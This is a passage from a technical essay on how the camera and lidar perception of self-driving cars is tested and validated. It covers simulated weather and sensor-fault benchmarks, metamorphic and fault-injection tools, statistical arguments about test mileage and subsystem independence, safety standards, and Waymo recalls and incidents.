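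Researchers still rely on these benchmarks. *Towards robust multimodal 3D object detection via visual foundation models* (2026) reports scores on KITTI-C and nuScenes-C averaged over severities 1 to 5. Such an average is hard to interpret unless the severity numbers correspond to something outside the benchmark.

### Two simulations of snow

BEVFusion averages 62.8 mAP over the five snow severities of nuScenes-C, but 28.8 over the five severities of snow that Zhang and colleagues simulated on nuScenes scenes in 2026. The table gives their results by severity, with the lidar-only detector CenterPoint for comparison.

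| Snow severity | BEVFusion | CenterPoint |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.4 | 54.7 |
| 2 | 48.8 | 43.1 |
| 3 | 28.1 | 28.5 |
| 4 | 7.0 | 11.9 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| Average | 28.8 | 27.9 |
| Average in nuScenes-C | 62.8 | 55.9 |

The two tests used separately trained copies of BEVFusion, but these scored almost the same on clean data (68.5 and 66.9), so the difference must come mainly from the snow. The disagreement reverses in fog, so neither group simply made all its weather harsher than the other's. The next table gives BEVFusion's average score over five severities for each kind of weather.

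| Weather | nuScenes-C | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | 66.1 | 54.3 |
| Strong sunlight | 64.4 | 61.1 |
| Snow | 62.8 | 28.8 |
| Fog | 54.1 | 60.0 |

A developer who read only the first column would work on fog, and one who read only the second would work on snow.

This is because a severity number only selects a line in a list of program settings, and each group writes its own list. nuScenes-C simulates snow with a physical model for the point cloud and a separate effect for the images. Zhang and colleagues delete lidar points at random, jitter the rest, add false points and degrade the images. They write that they used the nuScenes-C settings, but their description of the method and their scores both suggest a different procedure.

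Xie and colleagues built a third benchmark, also called nuScenes-C. It defines snow in images by seven numbers, including a blur radius and a blending ratio, but none of them is a rate of snowfall. They chose their three severities to be challenging without destroying the detectors' performance entirely. That makes sense for comparing detectors, since there is little to learn if they all score zero, but it means the hardest level is based on detector performance instead of the weather. MultiCorrupt does state its snowfall rates, which range from 5 to 70 millimetres per hour.

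Severity can change which type of detector scores higher. In the lightest snow tested by Zhang and colleagues, BEVFusion leads CenterPoint by 4.7 points, but at severity 4 it trails by 4.9. Whether adding a camera helps in snow therefore depends on how much snow the test contains, and the two detectors' averages, 28.8 and 27.9, don't show this reversal.

Averaging also gives a blizzard the same weight as a flurry. Suppose that 80% of a city's snowy driving takes place at severity 1, 15% at severity 2, 4% at severity 3 and 1% at severity 4. BEVFusion's average would then be 56.0 instead of 28.8. (The shares are invented.)

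### Misalignment in KITTI-C and nuScenes-C

Dong and colleagues simulate spatial misalignment the same way in their two benchmarks, nuScenes-C and KITTI-C, by adding random errors to the sensor alignment. In nuScenes-C this lowers BEVFusion's score only from 68.45 to 68.39, but in KITTI-C it roughly halves the scores of EPNet and Focals Conv.

Other tests show that BEVFusion is sensitive to misalignment. Rotations of about 1 degree clearly lowered its score in MultiCorrupt, and Kårefjärds and colleagues found the same with a similar detector. The misalignment errors in nuScenes-C therefore probably have a much smaller effect than "severity 5" suggests.

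The size of the error may not explain the whole difference. EPNet and Focals Conv attach image features to lidar data, so a wrong angle can give the points on a car the features of the road beside it. BEVFusion's camera features land in the wrong squares, but its lidar map is still correct. The scoring also differs. Under KITTI's overlap rule, an average-sized car box fails if it is 29 centimetres too far to one side, but nuScenes would accept it even at its strictest limit of half a metre.

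Physical units would make such results easier to compare. Zhang and colleagues use them in a separate misalignment test, with levels of 1 degree and 10 centimetres, 2 degrees and 20 centimetres, and 5 degrees and 50 centimetres. But they measure delays in frames, as do Dong and colleagues. The nuScenes lidar scans 20 times a second, but the dataset has labels only every half second. A car approaching at a relative speed of 20 metres per second gets 1 metre closer during a one-frame delay if a frame is a lidar scan, and 10 metres closer if it is a labelled frame.

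### Simulated damage and real weather

Dong and colleagues accept that a gap remains between their corruptions and reality, and discuss it in an appendix. They report that detectors' performance in their simulated weather is consistent with performance on real recordings of bad weather. But a simulation can rank detectors correctly and still overstate how well they perform in real conditions. Suppose three detectors score 60, 50 and 40 in simulated snow and 45, 30 and 15 in real snow. The ranking is the same in both, and the correlation between the two sets of scores is exactly 1, but the simulation overstates the worst detector's real score by 25 points.

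*Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025) makes the most direct comparison so far. It took image networks trained on Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes, and tested them on simulated corruptions of medium severity and on ACDC, a set of real images taken in adverse conditions. Networks that did well on the simulated corruptions tended to do well on the real images. The correlation was very strong for the average over all corruptions and even stronger for each network's worst corruption.

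This comparison supports using simulated damage to choose between networks. It is weaker evidence that the simulation reproduces the weather, because a better network may do better on any images. Dong and colleagues similarly found on their own benchmarks that detectors with higher scores on clean data usually scored higher on corrupted data too. The comparison also used only camera images, so it did not test whether a simulator damages camera and lidar data in the right proportion, which matters most for fusion.

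*DispBench* (2025) appears to contradict this result, but it used only simulated corruptions. It tested networks that estimate distance from pairs of images. It tested versions trained on computer-generated scenes on corrupted scenes of the same kind, and versions trained on KITTI on corrupted KITTI images. The two sets of results did not correlate, and the paper concludes that corruptions of artificial scenes cannot stand in for real-world ones. The experiment shows that results from artificial scenes may not carry over to recorded ones, but it provides little evidence about real fog or snow.

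For fusion detectors, a convincing test would need synchronised camera and lidar recordings of the same roads in clear and bad weather, made with the same car. Testers could then simulate bad weather on the clear recordings and compare the results with the real bad-weather recordings. Zhang and colleagues leave real-weather sequences to future work, because precipitation, light, dirt and the sensors' own processing affect one another over time. A simulator that treats each frame separately will not reproduce frost building up on the lidar during a drive.

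BEVFusion scored 62.8 on nuScenes-C scenes with simulated snow, 5.6 points below its score on the undamaged scenes, and stayed ahead of CenterPoint. This score is a useful baseline for checking whether a new version of the same detector has become more fragile. It does not predict the detector's score on a snowy road in Sweden, or establish that snow is less of a problem than fog.

### Metamorphic tests and inserted cars

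Corruption benchmarks reuse existing labels, so they are limited to scenes that people have annotated. Metamorphic testing can work without labels. The tester makes a known change to the input and checks whether the output changes as it should. For example, if the detector reports five cars on a road and the tester adds a sixth that hides none of them, the detector should report the same five and the new one. If it still reports five, it has missed a car, and the tester can tell without having labelled the original scene.

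The method cannot catch errors that stay the same before and after the change. If the detector misses a pedestrian both times, its results still follow the rule.

Adding a car to camera and lidar data is harder than adding it to a photograph, because it must have the same position, size and heading in both. Gao, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *MultiTest*, describe a tool that does this for KITTI scenes:

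1. It finds the road surface in the point cloud and picks a place and heading there that do not collide with anything.
2. It chooses one of 1,674 computer models of vehicles and calculates where the beams of a virtual lidar, set up like KITTI's, would hit it. It deletes a few of these points and adds slight measurement errors.
3. It renders the same model as KITTI's camera would see it and adjusts the colours to suit the scene.
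4. It removes lidar points and pixels that the new car would hide. If an existing object is more than 90% hidden, the tool no longer expects the detector to find it.
5. It runs the detector and keeps the new car only if the detector's errors get worse by a set measure. Half of that measure is for missed objects, with nearby ones counting most, and the rest is for false detections and badly placed boxes.
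6. It repeats this for up to three cars per scene, with up to five tries each.

To check step 3, the researchers projected each inserted car's lidar box into the image and measured its overlap with the car there. The overlap averaged 0.82, compared with 0.01 when they combined two existing tools, one for images and one for point clouds. The combined tools put one car in the image and a different one in the point cloud, so a fusion detector that rejected the inserted car might have been right.

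Gao and colleagues tested four 3D detectors, three of which fuse camera and lidar, on cases built from 200 KITTI scenes. Inserting cars at random lowered 3D AP by an average of 9.0 points, and keeping only the insertions that made the errors worse lowered it by 22.8. This selection makes the second figure larger, so it does not estimate how often these detectors fail in ordinary traffic.

Adding a fifth of the generated scenes to the training data and retraining the detectors raised average precision by an average of 24%. This gain was measured on the remaining generated scenes. The detectors may have learned to recognise rendered cars, so the gain on real roads could be smaller.

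The tool finds failures caused by where ordinary cars are and what they block from view. Its database contains no overturned lorries or sofas, and it does not change the weather in the recordings.

### Detection scores and collisions

None of these tests shows whether a car would have hit anything. mAP gives each of the ten nuScenes classes the same weight. If a detector's AP for traffic cones falls from 70 to 0, its mAP drops by 7 points, and the car may hit some cones. If the same detector starts to miss one extra pedestrian in every thousand, its pedestrian AP drops by about 0.1 and its mAP by about 0.01, which is too little to notice in a table of results.

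The timing of missed detections also matters. If a detector misses a pedestrian in 20 of 200 frames over 20 seconds, the score is the same whether the misses are scattered or consecutive. Tracking software bridges scattered gaps, but 20 consecutive misses make the pedestrian disappear for two seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels 28 metres.

Testers can directly measure how perception errors affect driving by skipping the sensors and falsifying the list of objects that the planner receives. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2026) uses six kinds of error: deleting an object, inventing one, blanking out a region, delivering the list late, and making objects drift from their true positions, either in angle or in a straight line. The study ran 18,356 simulations of automated cars crossing a junction without traffic lights, 9,661 of them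 with false perceptions.

Five of the errors significantly raised the odds of a collision. The sixth, linear drift, did not, but it reduced the smallest distance between the car and the nearest vehicle. A test that counted only crashes would have missed this loss of safety margin, and the same fault might cause crashes at a junction with less room.

The method works for any combination of sensors and detectors because it does not take them into account. For the same reason, developers cannot use it to estimate how often fog will cause a particular detector to report a car that isn't there. The results also come from a single junction.

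### Sensor faults in Apollo

A tester can also inject faults into the sensor data and run the complete driving system, so that the detector, the fusion step and the planner can each absorb the error or pass it on. *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Tian, Ding and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool called FADE that does this for Baidu's Apollo with 16 camera faults and eight lidar faults.

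FADE first drives a simulated scenario with healthy sensors. If Apollo breaks no safety rule, the tool drives it again with a fault, such as a cracked lens, at several random settings. It scores each setting by how far the car strayed from its healthy path and by the extra risk

I = (shortest time to collision without the fault) − (shortest time to collision with it)

If the car's shortest time to collision was 4 seconds without the crack and 1.5 seconds with it, I is 2.5 seconds. A genetic algorithm combines and varies the highest-scoring settings, such as the crack's size and position, and tests the new ones. It stops when the best four settings have not changed for three rounds. A scenario counts as a failure for a fault if more than five of the settings tested led to a violation, meaning that the car hit something, blocked other traffic, sped, ran a red light or failed to reach its destination.

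The table shows how many of 100 scenarios counted against selected faults, averaged over ten runs.

| Fault | Camera | Lidar |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor turned | 0.6 | 95.0 |
| Sensor shifted | 0.6 | 90.6 |
| Broken lens | 34.2 | – |
| Lens partly covered | 25.8 | – |
| Mist on the lens | 0.2 | – |
| Colour shift | 9.4 | – |
| Lost beams | – | 60.8 |
| Interference from other lidars | – | 78.6 |

The algorithm searches for the worst settings, and some violations are as mild as holding up traffic, so these figures are not crash probabilities. Tian and colleagues leave the question of severity to later work.

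The first row still shows a marked difference between turning the camera and turning the lidar. Apollo's fusion can correct for a turned camera because the lidar supplies the positions, but when the lidar turns, those positions are wrong. A benchmark that disturbs only the alignment between the sensors would not find this failure, because it leaves the lidar points in the right place.

A reddish tint made Apollo classify a green light as red and stop at the junction, while a yellowish tint made it classify a yellow light as green and drive through. The nuScenes detection score cannot capture these errors because traffic lights are not among the ten nuScenes classes. Tao and colleagues had left open whether colour shifts affect driving, and these results show that they do in Apollo.

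FADE's results also depend on how it simulates sensor faults. Tian and colleagues ran the same scenarios and the same search with the corruptions from an earlier fusion benchmark. With those corruptions, misalignment caused violations in 52.5 scenarios instead of 95.9, and excess brightness in 9.6 instead of 28.1. Within FADE, rain on both sensors caused violations in 38.7 scenarios, while rain, snow, mist or mud on the lidar alone caused them in 85.8. Adding rain to the camera should not make the car safer, so the two faults probably differ in strength.

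The tool mostly injects one fault at a time, on the grounds that simultaneous faults are rare. It does combine faults that share a cause, and strong light on both sensors led to clearly more violations. It does not test combinations with unrelated causes, such as an ageing diode in fog.

### Collisions that another fusion rule would have avoided

A simulated car may crash because a sensor missed an object, because the fusion rule was poor, or because another driver made the crash unavoidable. In *Detecting Multi-Sensor Fusion Errors in Advanced Driver-Assistance Systems*, Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2021) built a tool called FusED to isolate crashes caused by fusion. They applied it to openpilot, a driver-assistance system that merges the outputs of a camera and a radar.

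In one simulated crash, a cyclist cut in 2.9 metres ahead of the car. The radar detected an object at 3.9 metres, while the camera placed it at 11.8 metres with 13.5% confidence. openpilot ignores the radar when the camera's confidence is below 50%, unless the car is moving slowly and something is close. It therefore treated the road as clear, and the car accelerated into the cyclist.

FusED counts a fusion fault at time t if

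min_j dist(S_tj, GT_t) + tolerance < dist(F_t, GT_t)

Here S_tj is the output of sensor j, F_t is the fused output and GT_t is the ground truth from the simulator. The formula means that at least one sensor was clearly closer to the truth than the fused output was. The distance measure allows errors of 4 metres in range, 1 metre sideways and 2.5 metres per second in speed, so the radar's reading of the cyclist counts as correct.

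A genetic algorithm then varies the types, speeds and movements of six other vehicles, favouring scenarios with many fusion faults and small gaps to the vehicle ahead. FusED reruns each resulting collision with a fusion rule that always uses the sensor output closest to the truth. If the collision no longer happens, FusED attributes it to the original fusion rule. This comparison requires everything else to stay the same, but delays between the simulator and openpilot had changed the outcome from one run to the next, so the researchers made the communication synchronous.

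The researchers found more than 150 such errors in two fusion rules, on a straight local road and a curved motorway. To avoid counting one error many times, they treated two crashes as different only if the car's speeds along the road differed.

The rerun shows that the correct information was available, but not that a practical fusion rule would have picked it, because no real rule can identify which sensor is closest to the truth. Trusting the radar more often would have prevented the collision with this cyclist, but might have made the car brake for objects that weren't there in other situations. FusED also discards collisions in which both sensors were wrong, so it will not find common-cause failures.

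### Paper, confetti and a torch on the test track

A track test replaces the simulated sensors with real ones. Tian and colleagues tried to reproduce violations that FADE had found, using a real vehicle running Apollo. They covered part of the camera lens with paper, scattered confetti on it to imitate mud, turned and shifted the lidar by hand, and shone a powerful torch at both sensors. For each fault, they selected ten cases to repeat, and they made this selection five times.

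| Fault | Violations reproduced, average |
|---|---|
| Lens partly covered | 60% |
| Dirt on the lens | 62% |
| Lidar turned | 82% |
| Lidar shifted | 80% |
| Strong light on both sensors | 92% |

When the simulator predicted a violation, it was usually right. The experiment does not measure how often the simulator wrongly predicts a safe drive, because it tested only cases that had failed in simulation. To measure that, the team would have had to repeat some of the many scenarios that Apollo passed in simulation with mist on the lens.

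The team used cardboard boxes in place of other road users for safety. A box is a solid obstacle for the lidar, but a camera network trained on people and cars may not recognise it, which could make Apollo look worse than it is. The team also left out faults that would have damaged the sensors, such as a cracked lens.

Tests on public roads include real pedestrians, real dirt and combinations of conditions that no one has thought to simulate. However, testers cannot control what happens, so they cannot schedule dense fog or repeat a near miss with a different fusion rule. A rare failure may not occur at all in the distance they are able to drive.

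## How much evidence shows that perception is reliable enough

A long drive without failures is evidence of reliability, because a system that failed often would probably have failed along the way. Part of validation is using such drives to estimate how often the system could be failing. Testers look for failures and may choose the worst conditions they can think of, so their results can't be used to estimate the failure rate in ordinary traffic. Validation needs a sample of driving in which conditions such as rain, pedestrians and roadworks are about as common as they will be when the vehicle is in service.

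### Zero failures in n trials

Suppose that each trial fails with probability p, independently of the others. The probability of getting through n trials without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which so clean a run would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n. For example, if a detector finds the pedestrian at each of 300 crossings, its miss rate per crossing is probably below 1%.

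Three hundred frames cannot replace 300 crossings, because a camera records that many frames in half a minute, and if a grey coat hides someone from the detector in one frame, it will probably do so in the next. Cars that run the same software can also make the same mistakes. On 18 May 2026, seven Waymo cars drove between cones into closed motorway lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). These seven entries are much weaker evidence about the failure rate than seven unrelated ones would be.

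Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, applied this reasoning to road deaths in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American drivers were causing 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that an automated car does no worse, a developer would need 3/0.0000000109, or 275 million, miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years. Each death raises the requirement:

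| Deaths during the test | Miles needed for the same bound |
|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 435 million |
| 2 | 578 million |
| 3 | 711 million |

A system that is safer than human drivers can easily fail a test that requires it to drive 275 million miles without a death. A system exactly as safe as human drivers has a 5% chance of passing, one twice as safe has a 22% chance, and one ten times as safe has a 74% chance.

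Developers can test over fewer miles by counting something more common than deaths, such as dangerous misses by the detector. Three million miles without one would show, with about 95% confidence, that the rate is below one per million miles. But the detector does not record the objects it misses, so people or better software would have to check the recordings, which would run to some 120,000 hours at 25 miles per hour. The developer would also need to know what share of dangerous misses lead to a death, which is hard to measure because deaths are rare.

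### After a software update or a move

The 3/n rule assumes that the system stays the same for all n trials, which is rarely true of a commercial fleet. Waymo's system passed 100 million miles in July 2025 and was adding about two million a week, according to NHTSA (2025). Most of the fleet received a new release in mid-September, and Waymo began replacing that release on 5 November. In those seven weeks the cars covered about 14 million miles. Even with no deaths, that distance alone would show only that the release causes fewer than 21 deaths per 100 million miles, about 20 times the human rate that Kalra and Paddock used.

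To add the earlier miles, a developer has to argue that the update changed nothing important. This release shows how that argument can fail. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the software already had features that made a car move on if it was blocking a bus or another priority vehicle. The release changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. After that, the software sometimes treated a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking it, and the car drove past while the bus's red lights were still flashing. The older features had not caused this behaviour before the release, so the 100 million miles driven by July included no examples of it.

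Engineers could compromise by giving old miles less weight. If each of the 100 million old miles counts as a quarter of a mile, the total is 39 million and the bound falls to 7.7 deaths per 100 million miles. However, the weight of a quarter is a judgement about the software and can't be calculated from the mileage.

Moving a system to a new place weakens the evidence for its reliability, even if the software stays the same. Suppose a system has driven 275 million miles without a death, 1% of them in snow. It has driven only 2.75 million miles in snow, so the upper bound on its death rate there is 109 per 100 million miles. In a city where a fifth of driving takes place in snow, snow driving alone could contribute as many as 22 deaths per 100 million miles. The original result doesn't support a stronger claim about that city unless the developer can show that the detector works as well in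 snow as in clear weather.

### Mobileye's case for validating subsystems separately

Mobileye, an Israeli supplier of driver-assistance and self-driving systems, argues that developers can avoid most of this driving by dividing perception into subsystems that do the same job with different sensors. Its own design has one subsystem with only cameras and another with only radar and lidar. Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua set out the statistical argument in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). They aim for one dangerous error in a billion hours of driving, about a thousandth of the human rate of fatal accidents. Validating the whole system directly would take three billion hours without an error.

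For two subsystems, the argument has four premises:

1. The car makes a dangerous error only if both subsystems fail at the same moment.
2. Each subsystem can do the whole task alone.
3. The developer measures each one's failure rate in driving that resembles the car's future service.
4. The subsystems fail independently.

The joint failure rate is then p₁ × p₂. Each subsystem can fail up to once in 31,600 hours, because the square of 1/31,600 is about one in a billion. By the 3/n rule, demonstrating that rate for each subsystem takes about 95,000 hours without a failure, and the same recorded drives can be used to test both. The Mobileye paper likewise puts the requirement at about 10⁵ examples instead of 10⁹.

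The premise that the system fails only when both subsystems fail at once holds for missed objects if the system reports anything that either subsystem detects, but the false alarms of both subsystems then add up. The paper therefore treats misses and false detections separately. It also considers a majority vote among three subsystems, where the chance that two are wrong is about 3p².

Radar and lidar can both detect a lorry, but neither can tell a red light from a green one, so a radar-lidar subsystem does not reduce the data needed to validate traffic light recognition. The saving in validation data also does not extend to parts that both subsystems share, such as the planner, the map and the power supply.

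### What would establish independence

Shalev-Shwartz and his co-authors allow the subsystems to be somewhat dependent, as long as their joint failure rate is at most c × p₁ × p₂, where c is a constant. If c is 10, each subsystem needs only about three times as much data as it would if they were independent, so mild dependence is a minor problem.

Shared causes can make c much larger. If they account for a tenth of each subsystem's failures, as in the earlier common-cause calculation, both subsystems fail together once every 316,000 hours, roughly 3,200 times the target rate.

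Testing each subsystem separately would not reveal this. If one hour in 1,000 is foggy and each subsystem fails only in fog, once per 100 foggy hours, then each fails once in 100,000 hours and easily passes its own test. But even if their failures within the fog are independent, both fail together once in ten million hours, which is a hundred times the permitted rate.

The Mobileye paper's defence is that different sensors make different mistakes. Irrelevant metal objects cause trouble for radar but not for cameras. Fog affects both cameras and lidar, but cameras tend to miss objects while lidar falsely detects objects in the droplets. This contrast is only partly right, because Bijelic and colleagues found in their fog chamber that lidar also misses distant objects. The argument is stronger for pairing a camera with radar than with lidar.

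Measuring directly whether the two subsystems fail independently would save no time over validating the whole system. To show that the radar-lidar subsystem fails in no more than one in 31,600 of the camera's failures, a tester would need about 95,000 camera failures during which the radar-lidar subsystem kept working. If the camera fails once in 31,600 hours, collecting them would take three billion hours, the same time needed to validate the whole system.

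Disproving independence takes much less data. If the radar-lidar subsystem also fails in two of the first 100 camera failures, the overlap is some 600 times larger than independence predicts. Developers should therefore replay each recorded failure of one subsystem through the other. They can also estimate how often both fail together by measuring each subsystem's failure rate separately in fog, at night, in glare and for each kind of object. They would multiply the two rates within each condition, weight each product by how often that condition occurs, and add up the results. This estimate accounts for every shared cause that someone has thought to list, but not for one that nobody has listed, such as a vehicle missing from the recordings that trained both subsystems.

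An experiment with ordinary software suggests that camera and radar subsystems may not fail independently. John Knight and Nancy Leveson (1986) had 27 programmers write the same program separately and ran all the versions on a million inputs. Versions failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict, apparently because some inputs were hard for everyone. Camera and radar subsystems differ more than those programs did, since they receive different data, but a half-hidden child can be hard for both to detect.

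### Known and unknown scenarios in ISO 21448

Developers can organise this search with ISO 21448, the standard on functional insufficiencies, which sorts driving scenarios by whether the developer knows of them and whether the system's behaviour in them is hazardous. The examples here are for a pedestrian detector.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Pedestrian in daylight, detected in tests | Pedestrian in dense fog, missed in tests |
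| Unknown | Unusual hat that nobody has tested and the detector handles well | Unusual costume that nobody has tested and the detector misses |

Developers first try to reduce the number of known hazardous scenarios, which they can list and retest, by improving the detector or excluding dense fog from the operational design domain. They then look for unknown hazardous scenarios with tests and long drives, and argue that the risk from those they have not found, which they can only estimate, is acceptably low.

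The Good–Turing method, which I. J. Good and Alan Turing developed for code-breaking, offers one such estimate. Suppose that in a million miles a test fleet records 40 hazardous perception errors of 25 kinds, and that 15 of those kinds occur only once. Each of the 15 would still be unknown if the fleet had skipped the mile where it turned up. Their number therefore indicates how often fresh driving produces something new:

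rate of errors of unseen kinds ≈ kinds seen exactly once / distance driven

This gives 15 per million miles. If the fleet goes on to ten million miles and only four kinds have then occurred exactly once, the estimate falls to 0.4 per million. (These counts are invented.)

The result depends on what the engineers count as a separate kind of error and on whether they notice the errors. It is also valid only if future driving resembles past driving, so it would be too low for a fleet that moves from Phoenix to Stockholm.

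Progress may also be slow if there are many kinds of hazard and each is rare. Ten thousand kinds that each occur once in a billion miles would together cause ten errors per million miles. A fleet that drives a million miles would encounter about ten of them, and fixing those ten would leave 99.9% of the risk.

### What other standards ask of perception

The main standards require a safety case but set no minimum mAP or maximum number of missed pedestrians. Hodge and colleagues describe a safety case as documented evidence joined by a structured chain of arguments. A developer begins with safety requirements for the vehicle and works out what each trained component, such as a pedestrian detector, must achieve to meet them. Independent testers then check the component on data its developers did not use for training. Hodge and colleagues add that the developer has to maintain the safety case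 throughout the system's life, because the environment changes and evidence from operation can invalidate the case.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, applies this approach to AI in road vehicles. Developers who follow it specify what their datasets must contain, analyse how gaps or labelling errors could lead to hazards, and keep monitoring the network after release. For a lidar detector, they would state in advance which distances, weather and kinds of road user the recordings must cover.

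UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, mostly lists points that a safety case must address. For perception, a developer has to argue that the detector's classes cover what the vehicle will encounter, and has to address misses, false detections, degraded sensors and unfamiliar objects. The standard also calls for measurements in service that reveal when an assumption in the safety case is wrong. It sets no test distance or pass mark, so the result depends on how critically the assessors read the argument.

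The planned UN regulation on automated driving systems would require a safety case for approval. A UN working party agreed on a draft in January 2026 and sent it to the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, which had scheduled a vote for June. The draft combines an audit of the manufacturer's safety management with track tests, road tests and reporting from vehicles in service. It requires the perception system to detect the objects and events that matter for driving within its operational design domain, and to recognise when the vehicle is about to leave that domain. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA mostly intervenes after defects appear.

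### The flood recall of 2026

Waymo's recall for flooded roads shows how difficult it can be to tell from outside whether perception failed. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a speed limit of 40 miles per hour. It "detected potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed", according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo wrote and NHTSA published. The planner may have received a clear warning and kept the car moving, or the perception software may have detected the water without being able to judge its depth, which neither a camera nor a lidar can measure reliably from the surface. The report does not settle which happened, because the field for the cause is blank.

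As an interim remedy, Waymo changed its maps and weather rules to keep cars away from fast roads that might flood. This in effect narrowed the operational design domain but did not improve perception. In its letter acknowledging the recall, NHTSA (2026) noted that Waymo had not yet described a final remedy and required Waymo to submit an amended report.

In May a storm in Atlanta exposed a limit of the interim remedy. *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2026) reports Waymo's statement that the streets flooded before the weather service had issued a flash flood advisory. One of the newspaper's videographers was a passenger in a car that got stuck three times. She said it drove into one flooded road at normal speed and later chose the lane with more water under a bridge. If she is right about the speed, the car either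 did not detect the water or judged it to be shallow, so her account is stronger evidence of a perception failure than the recall report is. Waymo said it would improve the cars' ability to detect and avoid flash floods.

Flooding stopped the service again in November. Campbell (2026), in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, reports that several cars caused traffic jams because they could not get through flooded streets. This may not be the same defect, because a car that detects deep water and stops in front of it also blocks traffic.

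### The school-bus query

NHTSA is also examining whether the school-bus recall remedy worked. Between 5 and 17 November 2025, Waymo updated all 3,067 affected cars so that they would no longer prioritize clearing the way over waiting for the bus. According to the recall report, the update followed "successful validation" and the cars' sensors had been fully functional throughout.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a query covering 2,895 vehicles because most of the reported incidents had happened after the update, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). The query is meant to determine what caused the later incidents and whether the remedy was adequate. NHTSA has not yet found that the remedy failed.

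At least one later incident differed from the one in the recall report. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Five other vehicles passed the same bus. The car had recognised enough to stop, but the NTSB's preliminary account does not explain why it sent the question. The software may have had low confidence in its reading of the lights, or Waymo may have designed it to request confirmation every time. An update that stopped cars from giving way to the bus would not have prevented this error.

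Waymo says it has received no citations around school buses since March 2026. In a statement quoted in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026), the company mentions thousands of encounters with school buses a week. If that means 2,000 a week over 20 school weeks, zero violations in 40,000 encounters would put the violation rate below about one in 13,000 by the 3/n rule. But a citation requires a camera or a police officer to record the violation, and many of those buses were probably moving and did not require the car to stop. Waymo may also have changed the software again during those months.

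### What recalls and crash rates reveal about perception

Recalls are most informative when the report describes what the software recognised. The July 2026 recall of 3,871 cars for entering motorway construction zones is the clearest evidence of a perception problem. NHTSA's recall report states that in six incidents in Phoenix, the cars "did not recognize and drove past ramp closure signs". For the Bay Area incidents, it gives two possible causes: the cars failed to recognise the construction zone, or they prioritised avoiding other hazards too highly. It does not state how much each contributed.

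All affected cars had the updated software by 29 June. On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). California's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred the company from the state's motorways. Waymo filed another recall for closed lanes on 19 November and was still working on the remedy (The Straits Times, *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*). The recurrence shows that Waymo's validation of the June update missed at least one relevant kind of closure, but not whether the cars failed to recognise the closure or recognised it and entered anyway.

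Outsiders cannot calculate a failure rate from recall reports, which give the number of cars that had the software but not how many flooded lanes, closures or stopped buses those cars encountered. Thirteen wrong entries into construction zones would be a failure rate of 13% if the cars had encountered 100 such zones, but 0.013% if they had encountered 100,000. A company that monitors its fleet closely may also find and report more defects than one that does not.

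Crash rates account for the distance driven, and Waymo's are low. The company reported 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers and 92% fewer with injured pedestrians. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) cites these figures and says two independent analyses support the claim that Waymo's cars are safer. By November 2026, Waymo claimed 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer crashes with injuries. A separate analysis of federal data in the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) found that the company's crash rate per million miles is falling.

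Chance is unlikely to explain differences this large in common kinds of crash. In an invented example that matches the claimed 82% reduction, human drivers would have had 500 injury crashes over the same distance and Waymo 90. Random variation would make Waymo's count uncertain by only about 20% either way. A more serious doubt is whether the human drivers in the comparison used similar roads at similar times and in similar weather. Deaths are still too rare for a firm conclusion. Waymo had driven 170 million miles without a driver when it made the flood recall, according to Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars*. Even with no deaths over that distance, the upper bound on its death rate would be 1.8 per 100 million miles, above the human rate of 1.09.

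A low injury-crash rate limits how much harm perception errors can be causing, because the rate includes injury crashes caused by missed objects. This limit applies only to the conditions in which the cars drive, so it does not cover motorways while Waymo keeps its driverless cars off them, or storms in which it suspends service.

The crash rate also leaves out errors that cause no crash. None of the school-bus violations in the 2025 recall led to a collision, so the company's crash statistics didn't include them. A detector could miss a pedestrian for a second on many journeys without affecting the rate, as long as the pedestrian stayed on the pavement.

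Conversely, a crash can happen even when perception works. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who ran into the road from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, leaving her with minor injuries. Waymo says its system detected her as soon as she began to emerge and braked from 17 to under 6 miles per hour, and that in its model an attentive human driver would have hit her at 14. If that account is accurate, the system could not have detected her sooner. NHTSA is investigating how the car was meant to behave near schools, including whether it keeps to the speed limit there.
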